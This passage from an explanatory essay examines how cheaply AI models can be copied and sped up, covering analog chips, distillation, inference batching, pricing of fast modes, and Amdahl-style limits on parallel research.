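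The delay may be a bigger problem than the price. If a laboratory replaces its best model every six months, a chip that takes two months to arrive will miss a third of the time its model is the laboratory's best. Owners can still adapt the model to a task, because the chip has some ordinary memory where they can load small sets of extra weights (LoRA adapters). Copies could also pool what they learn by averaging those extra weights, while the weights built into the chip stayed the same.

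HC1 also holds far fewer weights than leading AI systems have. Taalas expects each chip in its next generation to hold 20 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips. At least one large manufacturer, AMD, thinks the approach has a future. AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and planned to combine the technology with its own graphics chips.

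Taalas's chip is probably the best evidence against the simple view that faster or more efficient hardware makes an AI harder to copy. If Taalas's claims are even roughly right, permanently fixing a chip's weights can make it much faster and more efficient, and each chip is still an exact copy. Analog hardware therefore has to compete with something better than the graphics chips that Hinton and Cannell had in mind.

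### Loading the same weights on different analog chips

For most analog chips now in laboratories, researchers train a network on digital computers and then write its weights to the chip. These chips don't learn from scratch in Hinton's sense. They can all start from one file, though it's uncertain how closely they will match it.

Analog chips save energy, but so far less than the brain analogy might suggest. In 2023 an IBM team reported a speech-recognition chip with 35 million analog memory devices that performed 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's H100, the leading graphics chip at the time, had a theoretical peak of about 2.8 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Comparing a research prototype with a commercial product is rough, but it suggests analog chips are about four times as efficient, rather than a hundred or a thousand. One reason is that they still need converters at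 the edges of each array, which use a lot of power.

Writing a weight takes several attempts. In *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025), the researchers repeatedly adjusted and measured each device's conductance until it was acceptably close to the target. A smaller allowed error made the weights more accurate but took more rounds. They could distinguish more than 32 levels, equivalent to five bits. The conductance can also drift after writing.

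To check a weight after writing it, a chip must be able to read it. An owner could use the same circuit to read the weights back later, so these chips already have most of the hardware needed for copying. The 2023 argument's scenario, in which knowledge is trapped in an unreadable device, therefore applies to a machine that nobody has much reason to build yet.

Two chips with the same weights may still behave differently. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) tested this by running one small network on five randomly chosen chips, ten times on each. The chips use adiabatic circuits, which save energy by recovering some of the charge that other circuits throw away. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes such circuits as slower, larger and less tolerant of noise. A single chip's accuracy varied little from run to run, with a standard deviation below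 0.14%. Differences between chips came from manufacturing. Across all the runs on all five chips, 90.3% of the test samples always got the same classification as in the original software.

For nearly a tenth of the samples, then, at least one run disagreed with the software. That may be acceptable for sorting images, where no answer depends on another. Other hardware does worse. *Evaluation of Wafer-Scale SOT-MRAM for Analog Crossbar Array Applications* (2025) found that variation between devices in arrays of magnetic memory reduced accuracy significantly, with a noticeable drop even at around 5% variation. The paper lists one type of device with a variation of 1.1% and another with 23.1%, so the choice of material matters a lot.

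Noise is a bigger problem for language models because they build on their own output. If noise makes a model choose a bad token, the model computes all later tokens from text that includes it. If noise causes a serious mistake in one token out of every thousand, a 1,000-token answer has only a 37% chance of containing none. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, try to avoid the problem with diffusion language models, which start from a text with hidden words and fill it in over several rounds. These models can use more context before settling on a word. In measurements that used a cluster of 16 analog chips, they tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in the weights as conventional models did.

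There are two more general remedies, and they have opposite effects on copying.

One way to keep the weights portable is to train the network to tolerate noise. The trainers add random errors to the weights during training, so that the network learns to give good answers despite them. They only have to do this once, and can then load the result onto any number of chips. The study of magnetic memory found that this could recover some of the lost accuracy. Büchel and colleagues did it at a larger scale in *Analog Foundation Models* (2025). Their retrained language models performed about as well under analog noise as ordinary models with weights rounded to four bits, so in effect they gave up some precision for portability.

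The other remedy is to adjust the network to each chip. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) recommends running the network on the physical array during training so that the weights absorb the array's fixed errors, which it describes as a key advantage over training elsewhere and transferring the result. This is a form of Hinton's mortal computation that an engineer might use, but someone has to repeat the training for every chip. The devices also wear out after a million to a billion changes, so a chip at the low end couldn't keep learning for very long.

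The adjustment can be limited to a small part of the network. *OpenMENA* (2025), an open design for a memristor computer, writes the weights to the array and then retrains only a few other numbers, such as the biases, which are constants added to each output. A layer with a million weights might have 1,000 biases. For language models, Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, leave the original weights unchanged on the analog arrays and train a small set of extra LoRA weights to compensate for the hardware's errors. They chose this partly because retraining a full model can be costly. In their experiments with models of one and eight billion weights, reshaping the inputs to the arrays improved this training when the arrays' multiplications were noisy.

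So the practical choice is much less stark than the one in the 2023 exchange, because an analog chip can start with a rough copy of the weights and then receive a small correction specific to that chip. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a model of leading size. In March 2026, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) listed only analog studies of models with one to three billion weights, hundreds of times smaller than a model with a trillion.

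### Distillation as a way of copying

If the weights can't move, the outputs still can. Distillation lets a pupil learn more from each example than it would from the correct answer alone. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For the sentence "The cat sat on the", a teacher might give "mat" 60%, "floor" 20% and "sofa" 10%. The text it was trained on shows only the word that happened to come next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have been reasonable and by how much. The pupil adjusts its weights to make its own probabilities *q* match the teacher's probabilities *p*, usually by minimising

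−(*p*₁ log *q*₁ + *p*₂ log *q*₂ + … + *p*ₘ log *q*ₘ)

where *m* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Distillation works whatever hardware the pupil runs on, which makes it attractive for analog systems. DistilBERT, a well-known example from 2019, was a language model 40% smaller than its teacher that kept 97% of the teacher's score on a set of language tests. But a pupil that scores well on tests isn't necessarily a copy of its teacher. Stanton and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that a pupil often disagreed with its teacher even when it was large enough to match it perfectly, because training failed to find the matching weights.

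Distillation also transfers only the abilities that the examples bring out. If the teacher model can translate Icelandic but none of the examples contain any, the student model may never learn to. An exact copy includes even the abilities that nobody has thought to test. An owner who distils a model has to decide in advance which abilities to transfer, then check that the student has learned them.

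### What a copy may cost

According to an attendee's notes, published by justunsix in *Frontiers of AI*, Hinton concluded in a 2025 talk in Toronto that digital computation is preferable if enough energy is available. Commenting on a post by the gears to ascension, nicky went further, doubting that analog machines would find many uses unless they were several orders of magnitude cheaper, because the ability to duplicate a trained model was so valuable.

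A simple calculation can test this. All the prices in it are invented. Suppose that a firm wants a million AI workers for three years. It can train a digital model for $1 billion and run a million copies at $10,000 a year each. Or it can use analog units that cost a hundredth as much to run, but it must teach each one separately. For a single worker, the costs are

digital: $1,000 for training + $30,000 for running = $31,000

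analog: *T* for teaching + $300 for running

where *T* is the cost of teaching one unit. Digital is cheaper if *T* is more than $30,700.

This calculation leaves out the cost of the digital model that teaches the analog units. If the firm has to train that model first, the $1,000 counts as a cost on both sides and the limit falls to $29,700. The table starts from that figure and shows how it changes with the other assumptions.

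| Assumption | Most that teaching one unit can cost before digital is cheaper |
|---|---|
| Analog units cost a hundredth as much to run | $29,700 |
| Analog units cost a quarter as much to run | $22,500 |
| The firm replaces the model every six months | $4,950 each time |
| Electricity is only a tenth of running costs, and analog hardware saves nothing else | $2,970 |

Nicky's demand for a saving of several orders of magnitude looks too strong. A fourfold saving would already leave $22,500 for teaching, and a hundredfold saving would add only $7,200 to that. The cost of teaching matters far more than the size of the saving.

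By the usual rough estimate, training a pupil with a trillion weights takes about six operations per weight for each token, and computing the teacher's probabilities takes about two more. For a billion tokens, this comes to 8 × 10²¹ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 5,600 hours, which would cost about $11,000 at $2 an hour. At the same prices, the original $1 billion of training covered 120 trillion tokens.

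If a blank unit could learn everything from a hundredth of that material, teaching it would still cost about $13 million. No saving on electricity could make up for this, so digital copies would be far cheaper. But suppose the firm can first write approximate weights to the unit, and then needs only 10 million tokens, at a cost of about $110, to correct for its quirks. With running costs and a share of the original training included, each analog worker would then cost around $1,400 over three years, compared with $31,000 for a digital one.

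The result therefore depends on whether a new unit can start with a rough copy of another unit's weights. This makes the experiments on loading weights much more important economically than one might expect from their small networks. A truly mortal machine, which can learn only by imitation, is also the least likely to be worth building in large numbers.

The last two rows of the table show that the analog advantage might be fragile. Much of the cost of running an AI today is for chips and buildings, which a more efficient circuit doesn't necessarily make cheaper. Digital hardware will also improve. If something like Taalas's chip cut the digital running cost from $10,000 a year to $1,000, the limit for teaching would again be $2,970, even if the analog units were still a hundred times cheaper to run than the new digital hardware.

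The calculation also leaves out pooled learning. Analog units can't average their weight changes as digital copies can, because each unit's hardware is slightly different. They could send records of their experience to a shared digital model, but the firm would then have to teach what that model learned to a million units one by one, and pay for the teaching every time.

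## Why do present chips run many copies more cheaply than one fast one?

A chip must fetch a model's weights from memory every time it produces a token, and fetching a weight takes far longer than doing arithmetic with it. When hundreds of copies run together, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. A copy running alone leaves the arithmetic circuits idle more than 99% of the time, but its owner still pays for the whole chip. Spreading the weights over many chips makes one copy faster, but only until the communication delays between chips exceed the time saved.

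### Producing one token

A language model turns the text so far into numbers and passes them through its layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and sends the results to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. It can't work on two new tokens at once, because the second depends on the first.

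Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 billion operations. At one byte per weight, the chip must also move 70 gigabytes from memory to the arithmetic circuits, which can hold only a small part of the model at a time.

Nvidia's H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second and perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. For one copy of this model,

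time to read the weights = 70 gigabytes / 3.35 terabytes per second = 20.9 milliseconds

time to do the arithmetic = 140 billion / (1.98 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 0.07 milliseconds

The chip can do the arithmetic while it reads the weights, so the whole step takes about 21 milliseconds. One copy's speed is therefore at most the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights, or 48 tokens per second here.

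Whether that is faster than a person depends on how one measures human thought. In *What will GPT-2030 look like*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) assumed that people think at 380 words per minute, or about eight tokens per second. At that rate, the copy would be nearly six times as fast as a person. But he also cites an estimate of about 4,200 words per minute, obtained by expanding each flash of thought into full sentences. By that measure, the copy would be half as fast as a person.

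### Sharing one pass

If a second copy needs its next token at the same moment, the chip can use each weight for both copies before fetching the next one. The reading time stays the same and the arithmetic time doubles, but it was so short that nobody would notice. The arithmetic becomes the limit only when it takes as long as the reading. At one byte per weight, this happens when

number of copies = arithmetic rate / (2 × memory bandwidth)

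For the H100 that is about 295. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model increases the reading and the arithmetic by the same factor. The table shows the resulting costs if the chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Copies on the chip | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | $11.60 |
| 10 | 48 | 480 | $1.16 |
| 100 | 48 | 4,800 | $0.12 |
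| 295 | 48 | 14,100 | $0.04 |
| 590 | 24 | 14,100 | $0.04 |

Up to 295 copies, each additional copy adds almost nothing to the total cost. Beyond that, additional copies slow one another down and the cost per token stops falling. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses the same reasoning to estimate costs, treating the price of a token as inversely proportional to the batch size. Energy per token falls less steeply, because a chip draws less power when its arithmetic circuits are idle.

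Steinhardt's earlier post *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022) works through a small example on the A100, the H100's predecessor. With one input, reading the weights took 330 microseconds and the arithmetic took 1.6, so the chip used only 0.5% of its arithmetic capacity. With 256 inputs, the step took about 400 microseconds. Each input waited about a fifth longer, but the chip time per input fell by a factor of more than 200.

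Even a single copy benefits from sharing when it reads, because all the tokens of a prompt are known in advance and the chip can process hundreds of them in one pass. This helps explain why AI companies charge less for reading than for writing. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens that Claude Opus 4.6 read and $25 per million that it wrote.

Cannell described the advantage of running many copies in 2015, with a formula:

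*B* × flops = *M* × *F* × *N*

Here flops is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, *M* is the number of copies, *F* is the number of steps each copy takes per second, and *N* is the number of synapses, or connections, in the network. *B* is the efficiency of the software, where 1 means that it uses the chip fully. In Cannell's example, a graphics chip that could perform a trillion operations per second could run 100 copies of a network with a billion synapses at 10 steps per second each, which makes *B* equal to 1. A single copy might run at only about 50 steps per second, which makes *B* 0.05. That copy would be five times as fast, but the owner would give up 95% of the chip's output.

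That example describes the hardware of 2015. On the Titan X, a leading graphics card that year, arithmetic would have become the limit at about 36 copies with four-byte weights. The H100's figure is eight times higher because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. If this continues, running a single copy will leave an even larger share of each new chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

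In Cannell's example, each of the 100 copies also runs more slowly than a single copy would. The simple calculation doesn't predict this slowdown, partly because it leaves out everything the chip has to read besides the weights.

### Working memory and experts

Each copy's working memory adds to what the chip has to store and read. The model uses all the earlier tokens to choose the next one. To avoid recomputing everything about them each time, the software saves some intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, in a key-value cache. Copies with different conversations can't share this cache.

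The cache can take up a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, a model of the size in the example, stores about 0.33 megabytes per token at two bytes per number. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 70 gigabytes of weights leave 10 for everything else, enough for about 30,000 tokens of conversation. Divided among 295 copies, that is roughly 100 tokens each, or about a paragraph. A single chip would therefore run out of memory long before it reached the ideal batch size.

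The usual solution is to pool the memory of several chips, but long conversations fill that too. Nvidia engineer Karu Sankaralingam calculated in *Serving Intelligence* that Llama 3 70B needs 84 gigabytes to serve one user with 128,000 tokens of context, and 704 gigabytes to serve 32 such users, even though the users all share one copy of the weights.

The chips also have to read each copy's cache for every new token, and sharing doesn't reduce this reading. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the example of Mistral Large 2, whose cache grows by 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache to produce the next one. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so with seven copies the chips spend about as much time reading caches as reading weights. At $2 per H100-hour, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens, however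 many copies run together.

Sharing therefore saves much less in long conversations than in short ones. Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values to about 60 kilobytes per token, though this requires more arithmetic. Sankaralingam calculates that the model needs 651 gigabytes of memory for one long conversation and only 784 gigabytes for 32.

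Another complication is that many large models no longer use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights belong to separate groups called experts, and the model chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each such layer and chooses eight, or one in 32. A lone copy therefore has much less to read. But different copies choose different experts, so together they need more of the model. If the choices are independent, the share of the expert weights that *b* copies need is on average

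1 − (1 − 1/32)ᵇ

At each step, the chips must read about 3% of the expert weights for one copy, 64% for 32 copies and 96% for 100. If nearly all the weights belong to experts, going from one copy to 32 makes the chips read about twenty times as much per step, so each copy runs about twenty times slower and total output rises by only about 60%. The large savings come from adding copies after the chips are already reading almost all the weights. Because only one copy in 32 uses any given expert on average, keeping the arithmetic circuits of H100-class chips busy would take roughly 9,400 copies, instead of the 295 needed when every copy uses all the weights.

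A mixture-of-experts model can give a single user high speed, but only a company with thousands of simultaneous users can run it at the lowest cost per token.

### More chips for one copy

To run one copy faster, an owner can divide each layer's weights among several chips, so that each reads only its own part. Ten chips together have ten times the memory bandwidth of one, so they could in principle read all the weights in a tenth of the time.

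But each chip then has only part of the result. The chips must combine these parts before the next multiplication can start. Erdil assumes four such exchanges per layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 for every token. In the simplest version of the model, the chips form a grid and each exchange runs along a row or a column, which gives

time per token = reading time on one chip / number of chips + number of exchanges × 2 microseconds × (√number of chips − 1)

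Adding chips speeds up a single copy only to a point, after which more chips slow it down. Reading the weights of Llama 3 70B, at two bytes each, would take about 42 milliseconds on one H100 if the model fitted. Four chips give 89 tokens per second, and the speed peaks at 234 with about 26 chips. With 100 chips it falls to 162, because each chip finishes its reading in 0.4 milliseconds but the exchanges between chips take nearly 6.

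The delay in sending a message matters more here than the amount of data. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* says that data volume becomes the main problem only when chips exchange more than about 10 megabytes at a time. For a typical large model, that would mean a batch of 500 or more on each chip, which nobody aiming for speed would use.

In Erdil's equation, the maximum speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a copy 26% faster. Under reasonable assumptions about how designers scale models, the maximum speed also falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights would run at best a tenth as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. The version with 540 billion weights took 32 milliseconds per token and the one with 8 billion took 4, which is eight times as long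 for 68 times as many weights.

New chips have also raised throughput much more than speed. In Erdil's fuller model, Llama 3 70B can generate at most 105 tokens per second on the V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, and 152 on the H100 from 2022. Maximum speed rose 45%, while the chips' peak rate of 16-bit arithmetic rose about eightfold.

### Other ways to buy speed

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic circuits. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass over its weights. It can process them together, as it does the tokens of a prompt, because they are already available. The large model accepts or rejects each predicted token by a rule that keeps the probabilities of the final text exactly the same as if it had generated every token itself.

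Suppose the small model guesses five tokens and the large one accepts each with a probability of 80%. By Erdil's formula, a round produces on average

(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) = 3.4 tokens

If the small model takes a tenth as long per pass, the round takes as long as 1.5 ordinary passes, so the text appears 2.2 times as fast. In Erdil's fuller model, speculation raises a cost-effective speed for Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost per million tokens rises only from $6.54 to $7.33. The gain shrinks when the small model's guesses are often wrong, or when enough copies are running to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

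Storing the weights with fewer bits makes a model both faster and cheaper. Going from 16 bits to four speeds up Llama 3 70B from 83 to 122 tokens per second and cuts its cost by two thirds, though using too few bits makes the answers worse. A model can also finish sooner by writing less, so a wordy model at 100 tokens per second may take longer over a job than a concise one at 50. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* is about teaching models to give shorter answers, and it measures cost per correct answer instead of per token.

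Other companies use faster memory. Groq's chips keep the weights in memory on the same silicon as the arithmetic circuits and can read them at up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times the H100's rate. But each chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so 70 gigabytes of weights would need more than 300 chips. In 2024 Groq was only two to three times as fast as the fastest company using Nvidia chips. This roughly matches the cube-root rule, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9.

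Cerebras's enormous chips need to communicate with one another less often. In 2024 they ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights about three times as fast as the best service then available on Nvidia hardware. Taalas's chip and analog in-memory designs avoid fetching the main weights. In *LLMs can be faster*, Gwern thinks such chips deserve attention even if they sell poorly, because they help people imagine an AI far faster than a human without being much cleverer.

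### Steinhardt's exchange rate

Steinhardt proposed a rate for exchanging copies for speed. An operator can replace *k*³ copies with one that runs *k*² times as fast, and total output falls by a factor of *k*. With *k* = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies. If the originals ran at five times human speed, the fast one runs at 125 times human speed.

He derives this from how chips divide up a multiplication. Each chip handles a square block of weights for a batch of copies, so its arithmetic is proportional to the block's height times its width times the batch size. Making all three *k* times smaller cuts the arithmetic by a factor of *k*³. The data each chip must move is proportional to the product of only two of the three, so it falls by a factor of *k*². Moving data then limits the speed, so each step takes 1/*k*² of the original time and the chips work at 1/*k* of their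 capacity.

The cost per token rises with the square root of the speed. Doubling the speed would cost 41% more per token, and a tenfold increase would cost a little over three times as much. Steinhardt thought speedups of at least 100 times were possible this way.

Steinhardt's 2022 derivation mentions the delay in sending messages between chips but then ignores it, and Erdil disagrees with that choice. Steinhardt estimated that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, could produce a token in about 0.7 milliseconds on A100s, or roughly 1,400 tokens per second. Erdil's simple model allows 234 tokens per second for a Llama of the same size on newer chips. Steinhardt's estimate allows four to five microseconds for each multiplication and its delays. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* suggests that a multiplication which uses real chips well takes at least about 100 microseconds.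 A model that needs 200 multiplications in sequence would then take 20 milliseconds per token.

More recent modelling gives Steinhardt more support. Sankaralingam calculates that 128 well-tuned chips with fast connections could run DeepSeek-V3 at 2,400 tokens per second per user, almost 300 times human speed by Steinhardt's measure. Erdil's maximum for the same model on H100s is 215 tokens per second. Much of the disagreement is over a few microseconds per exchange. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so with four exchanges in each, 2,400 tokens per second leaves less than two microseconds for each exchange and the work around it. Erdil allows about 11 microseconds for the fixed delays alone, based largely on Nvidia's communication software.

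Public benchmarks have so far been closer to Erdil's figure. InferenceX, which Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) describe in *InferenceX v2*, repeatedly tests AI chips running open-source software. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reports two of its runs on Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than the H100, with one request at a time. Kimi K3 reached 220 tokens per second and GLM 5.2 reached 334. These figures may soon be surpassed, since SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) include an August piece on whether new software can make Nvidia's chips competitive with Cerebras and Groq at very high speeds.

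### What speed costs in practice

In another run of the same benchmark on the B300, with copies sharing the hardware, Kimi K3 generated 50 tokens per second for each user while each chip processed 6,083 per second in total, at an estimated cost of $0.10 per million. This total probably includes the tokens that the model read, and a coding agent reads far more than it writes. Dividing 6,083 by 50 gives 122, which is therefore probably higher than the number of copies each chip was serving.

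Prices give a more direct comparison. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Willison reported that it was 2.5 times as fast and cost six times as much, at $150 per million output tokens. At Steinhardt's rate, 2.5 times the speed should cost only 1.6 times as much.

*The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) argues that fast modes run smaller batches on the same chips and need no secret hardware. Smaller batches spread the cost of each hour of chip time over fewer tokens, so each token costs more. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. It says only that the model is the same and that the configuration puts speed ahead of cost.

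By June, the price of fast mode had fallen to $50 per million tokens on Opus 4.8, though it was still $150 on the older Opus models. If the standard price was still $25, fast mode had gone from six times the standard price to twice. Late in 2026, the fast price for Opus 5.5 was $40. This quick fall suggests that the original premium reflected scarce capacity or a high profit margin more than the physical cost of speed, although Anthropic may also have found cheaper ways to run the newer models.

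A copy that writes 2.5 times as fast at six times the price per token costs 15 times as much per hour, so the same money would pay for 15 ordinary copies. The table gives the equivalent number of ordinary copies wherever the figures allow it. The rows for 128 chips come from Sankaralingam's model and compare one copy at top speed with as many copies as the chips can serve at 42 tokens per second each. This comparison holds only if the top speeds are for a single user.

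| Case | Speed of the fast copy, relative to an ordinary one | Ordinary copies it replaces | Copies at Steinhardt's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell's example, 2015 | 5 times | 100 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 fast mode, at its launch price | 2.5 times | 15 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 fast mode, if the standard price was $25 | 2.5 times | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B on 128 chips | 50 times | 620 | 350 |
| Llama 3 405B on 128 chips | 19 times | 380 | 80 |
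| DeepSeek-V3 on 128 chips | 57 times | 2,700 | 430 |

Steinhardt's rate is too low in every row. It is close for a modest speedup at the lower Opus price, within a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, and too low by a factor of six for DeepSeek-V3, the mixture-of-experts model. A forecaster who used it for a large modern model would probably expect far too many fast copies from a given stock of chips.

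No single rate is likely to fit, because speed gets more expensive as an operator increases it. Erdil tried to explain the speeds at which companies served open models in 2024. Erdil's economic model matched the data best if customers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed. Companies would then have kept raising speed until another 1% added about 3% to the cost. At Steinhardt's rate, another 1% would always add only about 0.5%, so those companies would have profited from going faster.

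Near the maximum speed, a small gain in speed greatly reduces total output. Sankaralingam's model suggests that an operator who accepts a speed 5% to 10% below the maximum can get about five times as much output from the same hardware. An operator who wants fast copies would therefore do better to run several slightly below the maximum speed than one at the maximum.

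## Can many copies do the work of one faster mind?

Many copies can match a faster mind when the work splits into independent parts and the results are easy to check, but not when each step needs the result of the step before. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them add less than a thousand different workers would. But a faster mind often has to wait for experiments that run no faster than before, and then much of its speed goes unused.

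### Taking turns

A mind running at ten times human speed can do ten people's jobs by taking turns. Suppose it has ten contracts to draft. It works on the first for one second, saves its working memory, does the same for the other nine, and returns to the first after ten seconds. Each contract progresses as quickly as it would if a human-speed copy were drafting it. A computer can save and restore working memory exactly, so the fast mind wouldn't lose its place when it switched.

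Ten slow copies can't imitate one fast mind. If a proof has 100 steps and each uses the result of the one before, only one copy can work on it at a time. An owner who could have either for the same price should therefore choose the fast mind. On present chips, though, one fast copy costs much more than ten slow ones.

In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that a million desktop computers could solve scarcely faster than one. The solver had to square a number, keep only the remainder after dividing by another very large number, and repeat this with the result about 80 trillion times. Nobody could skip steps without knowing the prime factors of the number they were dividing by, which Rivest kept secret. He expected the job to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, finished in 2019 after three and a half years on an ordinary desktop processor. He was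 just ahead of a team whose chip, configured for very fast squaring, needed only about two months.

### The part that won't divide

Most jobs contain both kinds of work. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how this limits the benefit of extra processors, and engineers now call the result Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job must happen in sequence, and *N* copies share the rest equally, then

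speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

If 5% of a job must be done in sequence, ten copies finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 copies 16.8 times, and 1,000 copies 19.6 times. Even a million copies would finish slightly later than one mind running 20 times as fast, because adding copies doesn't shorten the sequential part.

The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. A laboratory with 1,000 copies might test 1,000 ideas in the time it used to spend on one. If the sequential part still takes 5% of the working time, the laboratory gets through about 950 times as much work. So copies are better for doing more work in a given time than for finishing a given job sooner. The benefit depends on the extra work being worth doing, though, and the 900th idea is probably less promising than the first.

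Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that a great deal of research is sequential. He thought the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because of a long series of discoveries that had to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, for example. He also noted that the chip maker Intel hadn't doubled its research staff to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast, which suggests that the company expected its best discoveries to depend on ones it hadn't made yet.

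### When the fast mind has to wait

Amdahl's law applies to speed as well. If a share *w* of a project goes on waiting for things that thinking can't hurry, then a mind *k* times as fast finishes sooner by a factor of

speedup = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *k*)

Suppose 30% of the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks ten times as fast would finish the project 2.7 times as fast, and one that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish it 3.3 times as fast. Thinking even faster adds almost nothing unless the experiments get faster too.

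Fields differ a lot in how much time researchers spend waiting for equipment or results. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where progress depends almost entirely on how fast people think, with astronomy, where faster thinkers would mostly spend longer waiting for telescope time. He argues that a laboratory that closes at night so its researchers can sleep must be short of thinking time, since otherwise somebody would keep the apparatus running. Most laboratories do close, so he infers that most research isn't limited by instruments.

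The test shows that faster minds would help, but not by how much. Equipment that runs eight hours a day can at most triple its output by running around the clock, and a researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast would reach that ceiling almost at once. Yudkowsky replies that a shortage of instruments would make better instruments the most valuable thing to invent, though he concedes that they take longer to build than a faster algorithm takes to write. He compares a fast AI to a whole civilization in a box with a slow internet connection, and argues that such a civilization would work hard to get a better connection.

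Yudkowsky doubted that faster hardware would keep driving an intelligence explosion, partly because processors had gained little serial speed since 2004. He expected larger gains from algorithms that need fewer steps to complete a thought.

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a society of emulated human minds, or ems. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, up to speeds far above the human one. An hour of an em's experience therefore costs about the same at any speed in that range, and employers can choose the speed to suit the job. Ems that control machinery run as fast as the machinery can respond, managers run faster than the workers they supervise, and a typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed.

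Fast ems would need to be close together to talk without a noticeable pause. At a thousand times human speed, a delay that feels like a tenth of a second lasts a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so a message and its reply could travel at most about 15 kilometres each way.

Hanson's assumption about cost doesn't hold for present chips, because each token costs more when a copy runs faster. So employers would have more reason to save high speed for work that others are waiting on. If 50 copies sit idle until a manager decides, it could easily be worth paying six times as much per token to run the manager faster.

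### How much a thousand researchers count for

Nobody knows what fraction of a research field is sequential, so economists usually describe the problem with a power. If *N* researchers work at once, their joint effort is

effort = *N*^λ

where λ is the parallelization exponent. At λ = 1 every researcher counts in full. At λ = 0.5, 1,000 researchers count as about 32.

| λ | 1,000 researchers count as | 1,000,000 researchers count as |
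|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 178 | 31,600 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Charles Jones introduced the exponent into growth economics in 1995 to account for researchers who duplicate one another's work. Economists estimate it by comparing research staff or spending with results such as patents or productivity. In a 2020 review of such studies, Sequeira and Neves put the average at about 0.2, but the estimates varied widely depending on what each study counted. In the well-known study *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Jones and three co-authors mostly assumed a value of 1.

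The estimates are so uncertain partly because ideas also get harder to find. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year while technology improves by a steady 2%. One explanation is that λ is 1 and each 1% improvement in technology makes the next one 2% harder. Another is that λ is 0.5 and each 1% improvement makes the next one only 1% harder. Both fit the data. But if the number of researchers suddenly increased 1,000-fold, progress would at first become 1,000 times as fast under the first explanation and 32 times as fast under the second. The number of human researchers has mostly grown gradually, so there is little historical evidence about the effect of such a large jump.

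The formula may also overstate how much extra copies help, because it puts no limit on how far they can speed up progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the staff, the factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because improvements have to go through several rounds of invention, installation and testing.

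All these estimates are based on humans, and copies of an AI might work together better. Yudkowsky thought that human science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He based this on what he admitted was an impression that progress had stayed roughly constant while the number of scientists rose sharply. If the reason is that discoveries depend on earlier discoveries, many AIs working together would be slowed too. But he thought human causes were more likely, such as bureaucracy, slow communication by speech, and the years of schooling that every scientist needs.

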